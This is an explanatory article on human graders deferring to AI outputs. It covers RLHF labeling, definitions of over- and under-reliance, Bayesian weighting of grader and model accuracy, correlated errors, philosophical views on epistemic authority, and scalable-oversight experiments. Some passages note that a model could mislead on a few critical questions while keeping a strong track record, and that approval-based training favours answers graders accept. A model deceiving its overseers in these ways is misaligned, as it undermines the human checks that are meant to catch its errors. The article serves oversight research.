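# Epistemic deference of human evaluators to AI model outputs

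## Human grading of AI output and what deference means

Developers of large language models pay people to grade what the models write. A grader reads an output and labels it, scores it, or picks the better of two. Developers use the grades to train the model further, to report how well it performs, and to catch bad outputs once the system is in use. These uses assume that graders can tell a good answer from a bad one. On hard questions they often can't, and then they may accept an answer because the model gave it. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, meaning that the grader relies on the model's answer instead of their own judgement about what is true.

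### One grade from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Suez Canal, and the reply includes the sentence "The canal opened in 1859." This is false, because digging began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869. A grader receives the question, the reply and the one sentence to rate.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a real task of this kind at Google DeepMind, in which raters assessed sentences from Google's Gemini models. Raters could search the web before choosing between "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed", "Accurate" and "Doesn't require attribution". They could also answer "Can't confidently assess" or skip the item, though the instructions asked them to try to avoid both. To score the raters, the researchers counted every verdict except "Accurate" as "Inaccurate" and compared the result with a gold label, the label treated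 as correct. The gold labels also came from human raters, whose work the researchers considered high quality.

Say the grader knows nothing about canals, assumes the chatbot has the date right, and marks the sentence "Accurate".

That label can go into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. One label about a canal changes very little, but the reward model learns from many labels, and it learns to predict whether people will approve of an output, whether or not they knew the answer.

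The label can also go into a measurement. If a developer reports that graders found 90% of a model's sentences accurate, that 90% includes the canal sentence. If the chatbot is already in public use, the label can be part of monitoring. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring in layers, with a cheap system that screens every output and passes the suspicious or unclear ones to more capable and expensive monitors. Where a person reviews one of those cases, a careless "Accurate" label closes it, and there may be no later reviewer to catch the mistake, whereas in training other graders may outvote a single bad label.

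### Deference, persuasion and checking

The grader could have arrived at "Accurate" in other ways. Checking means looking for evidence that does not come from the model, such as an encyclopedia entry, and would have turned up 1869. Persuasion means accepting the answer because of the reasons given for it. Perhaps the grader was convinced by reading in the reply that Ferdinand de Lesseps founded the canal company in 1858 and that the flat desert route needed little digging.

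A rough way to tell persuasion from deference is to imagine the same text coming from a stranger. A persuaded grader would still have reasons to accept it, while a deferring grader would have none, because the only reason to believe 1859 was its source. In practice the two overlap. The grader who found the explanation convincing accepted "little digging" on the model's word, so a good deal of persuasion relies on premises accepted through deference.

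Deference also comes in degrees. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes two views of how a person should treat output from a system more reliable than they are. On the preemptive view, the output replaces the person's own reasons for and against a claim. On the total evidence view, which Lange defends, the person weighs the output alongside those reasons, possibly giving it a lot of weight. A grader who vaguely remembers that the canal opened in the late 1860s would disregard that memory on the first view and still consider it on the second. Lange grants that preemption looks most attractive when a layperson has no prior beliefs to rely on. The two views nearly coincide in that case, because the grader has no other reasons to discard or weigh.

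Deference is hard to observe. If a model gives the date 1859 and a grader marks it "Accurate", the grader may have deferred to the model or may have independently believed the date was 1859. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by treating reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. To observe reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, a setup psychologists call a judge-advisor system. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the person's answer or merely agreed with it.

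Even this design measures deference imperfectly. A recorded switch shows that the grader changed their answer, but not whether they were responding to reasons or only to the source. A grader with no view also has to guess at the first step. On a question with two options, half of those guesses will match the model's answer by chance, and if the grader then defers to the model, the result will look like ordinary agreement.

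### The overseen model and the assistant

In the cases so far, the grader defers to the overseen model, whose output is being tested. Many graders now also have an assistant, a model that helps them judge. It might list flaws in the output, fetch evidence, or give its own verdict. Jain and colleagues distinguish an assistant from an AI rater, a model that produces the grade itself, although one system can do both jobs, as theirs did.

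A grader who defers to the model being overseen will mark any sentence it produces "Accurate", including a claim that the canal opened in 1859. When the grader defers to an assistant instead, the label depends on what the assistant reports. If the assistant reports "Inaccurate, the canal opened in 1869" and the grader copies that down, the assistant has checked the sentence but the grader hasn't, and the developer could have had the same label from an AI rater without paying a person. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there.

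The assistant may also be the overseen model. In open consultancy, for instance, a model argues to the grader for the answer it chose itself. An assistant that shares the overseen model's mistakes will tend to approve them, so deferring to it has much the same effect as deferring to the original answer.

### What a grader can do

A grader may have no firm view on a question, or may hold a view that the model's answer contradicts, such as distinctly remembering that a canal opened in 1869 when the model gives another year. Graders with no view who defer to the model lose the chance to look further but give up no knowledge. Deferring despite a contrary view means discarding the one piece of evidence that might have exposed an error. But the contrary view may itself be wrong, in which case a grader who stands by it will mark a correct output "Inaccurate".

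In either position, the grader can adopt the model's answer or abstain. A grader who has some view can also blend, by moving partway toward the model's answer, or override, by keeping the original judgement. Lange lists circumstances that count against deferring: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system plausibly did not use.

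The form on the screen limits these choices. Graders can record a blend of their own view and the model's only if the form has a scale. A grader whose confidence in 1869 drops from 90% to 60% has moved a long way towards the model, but if the only options are "Accurate" and "Inaccurate", the label is the same as if the grader had not moved at all. Abstaining is often the honest choice, but it is often discouraged. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong rating when they computed accuracy. That is a reasonable scoring rule, but a grader who has no view and has been asked not to say so may well adopt the model's answer because it is readily available.

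*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial answer. Experts who cannot solve a problem that crosses several fields can still say that a particular option is wrong. For example, someone who does not know when the canal opened, but knows that it was still under construction in the early 1860s, can rule out 1859. The paper's method uses these judgments as labels for evaluation and training.

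### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the biases behind them

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong and the grader would have done better alone. For example, a grader remembers 1869 but changes their mind after seeing the model's answer of 1859. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the model when it is right and the grader is wrong. For example, the model writes 1869, but the grader marks the sentence "Inaccurate" because they remember 1859 from a lesson about when the digging started.

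Researchers define appropriate reliance in different ways. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition says that reliance is appropriate when people agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. This definition ignores what the person would have done without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten followed this "traditional" view and ten followed the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

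| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Person's final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
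| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top row matters most for grading. Under the traditional view, a person who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it because the model agrees has over-relied, even though the model did not make their answer worse. The remaining two studies used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Under this view, switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one is "beneficial over-reliance", so the term does not always refer to a fault.

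Jain and colleagues measure reliance without using raters' first answers. They say that raters over-rely if people with the assistant do worse than people without it on items where the assistant is wrong. They measure under-reliance differently, as how often raters are wrong when the assistant is right, without comparing them to people who don't have the assistant.

Over- and under-reliance describe outcomes. Several psychological tendencies can produce them, and the same bad label may have any of these behind it:

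- **Automation bias**, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, define it, is the tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to contradictory information. A grader has an encyclopedia page open that gives 1869, skims past it, and marks 1859 "Accurate".
- **Confirmation bias** is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A grader who has accepted the model's date searches for "Suez Canal 1859", finds a page about the start of digging, and takes it as support.
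- **Anchoring**, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. A grader who would have given an essay 60 out of 100 sees a provisional 85 on the form and writes 78. The pull can operate even if the 85 is only a placeholder.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other. Recchia and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges may assume in advance that a generally competent model is competent at the task in question. Judges who assume this then look for evidence to support it.

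### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The canal is an easy case, because one search settles it. Shah and colleagues give a harder one, a contract of several thousand pages drafted by a model. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" might suggest only handling many items. Their standard is feedback as good as a person would give who understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. Most proposals use AI to get closer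 to that standard. For the contract, a second model could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly.

Such a proposal is hard to test, because if nobody can tell whether the model's answers are right, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. They continue until they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts then judge whether they have.

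Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no clinical training to get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. This seemingly artificial ban puts them in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperforms the best specialists, with no better expert to ask. Experts then check the results so that researchers can find the mistakes before they do damage outside the laboratory.

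Bowman and colleagues also describe a cheaper version that replaces the experts with gold-labeled test questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the original roles. The non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but lacks the development expertise to specify it fully or verify the result, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the model's specification.

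### The user and the grader

A user can gain by deferring to a chatbot. Someone who asks when a canal opened wants the correct date, and if the chatbot gets such dates right more often than they would, it is sensible to take its word, even though it will sometimes be wrong. How much more reliable the chatbot has to be, and how the user could know, are separate questions.

The developer already has the model's answer and wants the grader to provide independent evidence about whether it is right. A grader who defers to the model only repeats that answer. Let *a* be the probability that the grader marks a correct answer "Accurate", and *b* the probability that they mark a wrong one "Accurate". The label "Accurate" then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by *a*/*b*. A grader who always defers to the model has *a* = *b* = 1, so the factor is 1 and the developer learns nothing from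 the label.

Few graders defer on everything. A more natural habit, described by Recchia and colleagues, is to answer the question oneself if one knows the answer and defer to the model otherwise. This can look very successful. For example, a person who knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 70 right. Suppose the model gets 75 right, spread evenly, so it is right on 30 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60. If the person uses their own knowledge on the 40 and the model's answers on the 60, they score 85, well above either alone. But the model made 15 errors among the 60, and the person caught none of them. On harder questions the person knows fewer answers, and when they know none, the combined score is the same as the model's. This is why Recchia and colleagues want tests of oversight methods to show that the methods beat simple deference to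 the model under evaluation.

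## When a grader should give the model's answer more weight than their own

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the Suez Canal opened in 1859 or 1869. A grader picks one year, then sees that the model gives the other. If the grader only wants the true answer, they should first compare how often they and the model get such questions right.

### Two answers and independent errors

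Let *h* be the grader's accuracy and *m* the model's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the grader is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong than on any others. When the two disagree about a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. The model is right and the grader wrong with probability *m*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *m*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the model is right when they disagree:

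*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

Suppose the grader is right 70% of the time and the model 88%. Out of 1,000 questions, only the model is right on 264 and only the grader is right on 84, so when they disagree, the model is right about 76% of the time. They agree on the other 652 questions, and their shared answer is right on 616 of those, or about 94%. The grader's view is therefore informative, because agreement raises the probability that the model is right from 88% to about 94%, and disagreement lowers it to about 76%. But a grader who disagrees should still switch to the model's answer, because 76% is well above half.

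The calculation becomes simple addition in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The model's 0.88 has log-odds of 1.99, and the grader's 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. When the two agree, the sum is 2.84, which is a probability of 0.94. When they disagree, subtracting leaves about 1.14 in the model's favour, which is a probability of 0.76. A grader who is right half the time has log-odds of zero, so their answer should get no weight. Two graders at 0.70 who agree with each other against the model total only 1.69, so the model's answer should still be preferred. Three total 2.54, so their answer should be preferred, provided that their errors are independent too.

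Background knowledge adds another term to the same sum. This term is zero when both answers start out equally likely. If nine in ten sentences in a batch are accurate, every sentence starts with 2.20 in favour of "Accurate". Suppose an AI rater with 88% accuracy marks one of them "Inaccurate" and a grader with 70% accuracy marks it "Accurate", and each is as accurate on true sentences as on false ones. The total is 2.20 + 0.85 − 1.99 = 1.06, so the sentence is accurate with probability 0.74, and the grader is probably right despite being less accurate overall than the AI rater.

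### What the grader can add

If the grader knows only the two accuracies, and *m* is higher than *h*, they should use the model's answer whenever they disagree with it. They then score 88% on the 1,000 questions, the same as the model alone. A grader who keeps their own answer on a random half of the disagreements scores 79%. To score above 88%, the grader has to know which questions they judge better than the model does.

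Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this into a way of scoring experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the person as choosing between their own first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which the person takes the AI's answer. The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better on average. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who looks at each item and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. The gap between the two is the most that collaboration could add. In the example, the baseline is 88%, and the benchmark can't exceed 96.4% because both answers are wrong on 36 questions.

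A person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They can also follow it on the wrong items, which is discrimination loss. Suppose a grader takes the model's answer on 264 of the 348 disagreements and keeps their own on the other 84, exactly as often as a perfect judge would. If they choose the 84 at random, they score about 84% overall, which is worse than the model alone. Telling this grader to trust the model more or less in general would not help them choose the right items.

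Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but correcting the rate would have helped little because most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. They still beat the baseline, so they had some ability to tell when to follow the AI. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark from the same data they scored, which tends to overstate how well an ideal decision-maker would do, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

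This approach also changes what counts as over-reliance. A grader who follows the model on all 348 disagreements will be wrong on 84 of them. Under the traditional view, all 84 are over-reliance, even if the grader had no way to tell which they were. Guo and colleagues use the term only when people follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

### When both make the same mistakes

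The grader's and the model's errors are probably not fully independent, since a language model that learned from human writing may confuse the date digging began with the date the canal opened for the same reason a person does.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much such errors overlap. They gave 3,957 questions to 416 raters and to AI models. The tasks resembled AI oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. When they took the most common answer among three raters, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means independence. The table applies that correlation to the grader at 70% and the model at 88%.

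| Out of 1,000 two-option questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 616 | 677 |
| Only the model right | 264 | 203 |
| Only the grader right | 84 | 23 |
| Both wrong | 36 | 97 |
| Shared answer is right | 94% | 87% |
| Model is right when they disagree | 76% | 90% |

With the overlap, an answer that the grader and the model share is right 87% of the time, which is no better than the model's 88% on its own, so the grader's agreement is no longer evidence that the answer is correct. This grader labels 77% of the model's correct answers "Accurate" and 81% of its wrong ones, so the label very slightly lowers the odds that an answer is correct. A developer would learn as little from this grader as from one who always defers, even though this grader formed a view before seeing the model's answer.

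The numbers depend on the task, and the correlation here comes from a different one. Shi and colleagues picked questions on which both humans and models make mistakes, and their humans and main model had similar accuracy, 62.5% and 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, where independent errors would have given about 13%. But on another 12.7% of the questions, the humans were right and the model was wrong. Human and model errors also overlapped less than the errors of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, which had a correlation of 0.60. A person can therefore give a more useful second opinion than another AI of similar accuracy.

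Help from a model can increase the overlap between human and model errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human answer was right 36.7% of the time without assistance, but only 20.6% of the time when raters chose from candidate answers that Sonnet had produced. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the drop.

People can also misjudge how much evidence they share with a model. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study what economists call correlation neglect, or treating a recommendation as independent when it rests on evidence the person already has. Suppose a grader has read an encyclopedia article that gives the year as 1859, and rightly gives it a weight of 1.0 in log-odds. The grader also remembers a lesson that gave 1869, with a weight of 1.5, so they pick 1869. The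 model then answers 1859 because its training data contained the same article. If the grader treats this answer as a new source, they add another 1.0, which raises the weight for 1859 to 2.0, and they switch to the wrong year.

For a perfectly rational person, extra information never makes decisions worse on average. Amin and colleagues show that this guarantee fails under correlation neglect, when people treat the AI's information as independent of their own even though the two overlap. In their mathematical model, when a moderate share of the AI's information duplicates the person's, assistance makes decisions worse unless the AI is strong enough. When most of it duplicates the person's, assistance is never the best arrangement, and it is better for the person to work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

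A grader may also not know how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be certain that using an AI's estimate will beat ignoring it. They represent each party's estimate as a noisy measurement of the truth. If the person knew exactly how both estimates related to the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate would help. If not, adding some fraction of the AI's estimate to their own is sure to help only when

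γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimate that is noise)

Here δ is the smallest covariance the AI's estimate might have with the truth, and γ is the largest covariance the AI's errors might have with the person's. If half the variance in the person's estimate is noise, γ has to be less than half of δ. Negatively correlated errors always meet the condition, as long as δ is above zero. With positively correlated errors, the condition gets harder to meet as the person's judgement improves, so the guarantee mostly covers people with poor judgement.

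Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and at 0.22 on predicting the results of social science experiments. On the future events, their cautious combination did no better than the human forecasts after recalibration. Their standard is strict because it requires a guarantee in every case the person considers possible. A grader with good evidence about the model's accuracy can reasonably defer without that guarantee.

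### The question at hand

A grader usually needs to know how accurate the model is on the question at hand, rather than on average. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. Assuming independent errors, the formula gives the AI a 63% chance of being right when it disagrees with the humans. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5% and the humans' was 71.3%. Under the same assumption, the AI's chance drops to 38%, so the humans should keep their answer. Developers can also set a threshold on the model's confidence to decide whether the AI or humans rate an item.

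Questions can be sorted by subject as well as by confidence. Shi and colleagues found that humans corrected the model relatively often on tasks about deceptive AI behaviour, while on bias and fairness the model was much more often right where the humans were wrong. It isn't always clear which group a question belongs to. The canal question could be grouped with questions about history, questions about dates, or questions where a famous wrong date could be mistaken for the right one. The model's accuracy may differ in each group. The narrowest group is the most relevant, but it has the fewest past examples from which to estimate accuracy.

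If a model is well calibrated, its stated confidence can replace *m* for the item. A grader at 70% should defer to the model when its confidence is 95% (log-odds of 2.94) but not when it is 60% (log-odds of 0.41). The grader's own confidence can be used in the same way, so someone who averages 70% accuracy may warrant 95% on a topic they have studied.

Besides being calibrated, a model's confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that is right 88% of the time and states 88% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this separation for Sonnet at 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the confidence numbers to improve calibration didn't necessarily improve the separation.

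A track record is also a poor guide if the model has a reason to mislead. A model that answers 990 questions honestly and misleads on the ten that matter has a record of at least 99% if its honest answers are all correct. On those ten its log-odds are negative, so the grader should treat its answer as evidence against that answer, but the grader can't tell which ten they are. Reasons to mislead can be mundane, since training that rewards approval favours answers that graders accept, and open consultancy gives the model a side to defend.

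Finally, measuring *m* requires gold labels, which are hardest to get on the hardest questions. In practice, the grader has to use the accuracy measured on questions that people could check and hope that it holds for the harder ones.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have long disputed the same choice, mostly with human experts in mind. In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, in which the authority's belief replaces one's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that on this view one still has the old reasons, but they no longer count. For example, drivers who stop at a red light because the law requires it don't weigh the law against being in a hurry. Zagzebski allows that an authority can be an object or even a strategy, so not being a person doesn't rule out a chatbot. Lange calls the version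 of this view for AI systems "AI preemptionism".

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose someone makes up their own mind in every case and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. They make mistakes at the authority's lower rate when the extra weight leads them to adopt its view, but at their own higher rate when it doesn't. They can therefore match the authority only by deferring every time. The grader who scored 79% by keeping their own answer in half the disagreements, compared with 88% for deferring in all of them, is an example. Zagzebski adds a comparison with rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people bet on green about 75% of the time and do worse.

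Raz's argument assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", which amounts to saying that the grader has only the two accuracies to go on. Lackey and Lange reject preemption in favour of the total evidence view, and Lackey describes the expert as an adviser.

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that preemption goes especially wrong when the person and the authority already believe the same thing. If their errors are independent, a grader who agrees with the model should be 94% confident in its answer, and one who disagrees should be 76% confident. A grader who preempts sets their own view aside and is 88% confident either way. On a form with two buttons, both methods lead to the same label on all 1,000 questions. The difference matters when the form asks for a probability, or when the grader has time to look up only some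 of the answers and should start with the doubtful ones. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study on predicting re-arrest, they found that participants performed better when giving probabilities than when making yes-or-no predictions.

Absurd answers are a harder problem for preemption. Lackey imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, a recognised moral authority, declares that women are morally inferior to men. On the preemptive view, the pastor's declaration replaces all the churchgoer's contrary evidence, so believing it is rational. A grader would face the same problem if a generally reliable model produced the claim that the Suez Canal joins the Atlantic to the Pacific. Defenders of preemption can reply that such a claim shows the model isn't an authority on canals. But the grader needs their own knowledge of canals to recognise the claim as absurd, and preemption requires them to set that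 knowledge aside.

A better defence of preemption is that people are bad at choosing when to make exceptions. In the independent case, a grader who disagrees with the model is right only 24% of the time. Overriding the model helps only in the kinds of disagreement where the grader is right more than half the time. So whatever prompts the override, such as a vivid memory, must occur more than three times as often when the grader is right as when they are wrong. Having attended the meeting that an AI summary describes clearly meets this standard, because the grader has evidence the model may never have received, but a general feeling of being sure may not.

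The experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gave mixed results on whether people do better by sometimes overriding an AI. On the law-school questions, people chose when to override it well enough to score higher than either they or the AI did alone, though their choices were far from perfect. On the hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's verdict almost never did better than if they had simply accepted it.

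Lange's version of the total evidence view accepts much of this. It holds that users should defer by default, with exceptions such as when they have evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Unlike preemption, it keeps these exceptions open. Lange thinks this matters more with AI, because a system with a strong record gives few outward signs of doubt, so users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Lange also holds that few current systems would qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to notice its errors. Medical imaging tools that have passed clinical validation come close.

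Keren accepts that an authority's reasons are preemptive, but argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Zagzebski was wrong to model authority over belief on Raz's account of political authority. Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016) that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them works as a general policy. Adding can fail through correlation neglect, in which a grader adds a reason they already had and so counts it twice.

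Preemption, in which a grader sets aside their own reasons and defers to the source, is most dangerous when the source can't be trusted. A grader who does this has also set aside their grounds for suspicion. Lackey names one of her objections in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) after the expert who exploits people's deference. The danger matters especially for graders because their job includes catching misleading models. The total evidence view, on which graders weigh the model's answer together with their own reasons, is the better account of what they should believe. Raz's argument is still a warning to graders who have never tested whether they are usually right when they override the model. A grader who privately concludes that the model is probably right can still record their own independent verdict if the developer asked for one.

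### What the grader prefers

So far, the correct answer has not depended on what the grader thinks. Many grading tasks instead ask which of two summaries the grader prefers. A model may predict that choice correctly perhaps 88% of the time, but if it predicts the first summary and the grader, having read both, prefers the second, the prediction is wrong. Apart from misclicks and misreadings, *h* is 1 in the formula, so the model's answer cannot outweigh the grader's if the model's track record is less than perfect.

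Preferences often rest on facts. A grader might prefer a summary because they think it gives the right date for a canal. If the model points out that the date is wrong, the grader can defer to the model on the date and then see whether they still prefer the summary. A model could also try to predict what the grader would prefer after learning all the relevant facts. The natural way to check this prediction is to give the grader those facts and ask again.

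Questions about other people's preferences are factual. If graders are asked which summary most users would like, their own taste is only one piece of evidence, and the model's answer may be based on better evidence. Shi and colleagues included 800 questions on alignment and values and scored them against reference answers like the rest, so a grader who sincerely reported their own values could be marked wrong.

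It is harder to say when a grader should defer on moral judgements. Lackey describes someone who is unreliable at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. Taking the colleague's word seems sensible, which suggests that people can be better or worse at moral questions, not just different in taste. But Lackey also quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we have no independent check on who gets moral questions right. Without one, nobody can measure *m*, so a grader who defers to a model about whether a reply is cruel can't justify this by the model's track record.

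## Questions on which the grader has no firm view

A grader who knows no contract law has almost no basis for judging a model's answer about it. They can still question the model or look things up to check whether the answer is consistent. A 2022 experiment first made this approach look promising.

### Chatting with a model about exam questions

Bowman and colleagues had people answer four-option questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The rest came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes, so they relied on the chatbot, which had the full text, to find what they needed.

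| Share of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Human experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than either the model or people alone. The participants' notes suggested how. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on single facts and distrust its arithmetic. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions, to check whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

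The experiment's results for each task come from only four people, because the researchers dropped a fifth person who scored far above the rest without any help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They wanted people who lacked knowledge that the model had, so the exclusion makes sense, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Unlike graders in real use, participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the model, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

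Confidence grew more than accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence was 54% without the model and 80% with it. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

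Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts and counted messages. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper reports a wider gap in a replication with a stronger model, 3.61 against 5.80. This fits the habit of deferring only when unsure, since people who know the answer would hardly need the chat, while those who don't would chat for longer and then accept whatever the model tells them.

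On QuALITY the averages were 4.53 and 4.54, so the length of the conversation made no difference. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the time limit. Participants didn't know the plots of the obscure stories in advance and couldn't read them in five minutes, so they could answer few questions on their own. They could still check a quotation against the text in seconds, whereas a grader facing a question about evidence law has no such text to check.

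The message counts suggest that people used this strategy but don't prove it. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people use, and nobody randomly assigned participants to short or long conversations. Someone who simply deferred would need only one message, yet participants sent more than four on average even when they ended up right. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement.

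### The arithmetic of deferring when unsure

A short calculation shows how much the strategy could explain. Let *k* be the share of questions the person knows, *a* their accuracy on those, and *m*ᵤ the model's accuracy on the rest. Someone who answers what they know and copies the model otherwise will be right on this share of the questions:

*k*·*a* + (1 − *k*)·*m*ᵤ

If Bowman's MMLU participants either knew an answer or guessed blindly among four options, they must have known about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they then copied the model on the rest, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because real people have hunches, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have reached this score without catching any of the model's errors on questions they didn't know.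 The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the actual score. Checking quotations might account for the difference, though with four participants it could also be chance.

The table pairs a hypothetical person first with a weak model and then with a strong one. This person knows 30% of the questions, answers 95% of those correctly, and guesses among four options on the rest.

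| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on questions the person knows | 70% | 97% |
| Model's accuracy on the rest | 60% | 90% |
| Person alone | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Model alone | 63.0% | 92.1% |
| Person who defers when unsure | 70.5% | 91.5% |
| Model errors on questions the person doesn't know, per 1,000 questions | 280 | 70 |

With the weaker model, the pair scores comfortably higher than either the person or the model alone, as in Bowman's experiment. With the stronger model, the pair scores slightly lower than the model alone. The person and the model give the same answer on every question the person doesn't know, so the pair's advantage over the model depends only on the questions the person does know. That advantage is *k*(*a* − *m*ₖ), where *m*ₖ is the model's accuracy on the questions the person knows. It comes to 7.5 points with the weaker model and −0.6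 with the stronger one. Once the model is more accurate than the person even on the questions the person knows, the person would score higher by deferring on everything.

The person catches none of the model's errors on questions they don't know the answer to, and these make up 76% of the weaker model's errors and 89% of the stronger one's. A test of oversight should therefore measure whether the person does better than the model on questions where they started with no idea.

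### Questioning a model about surgery, law and Lojban

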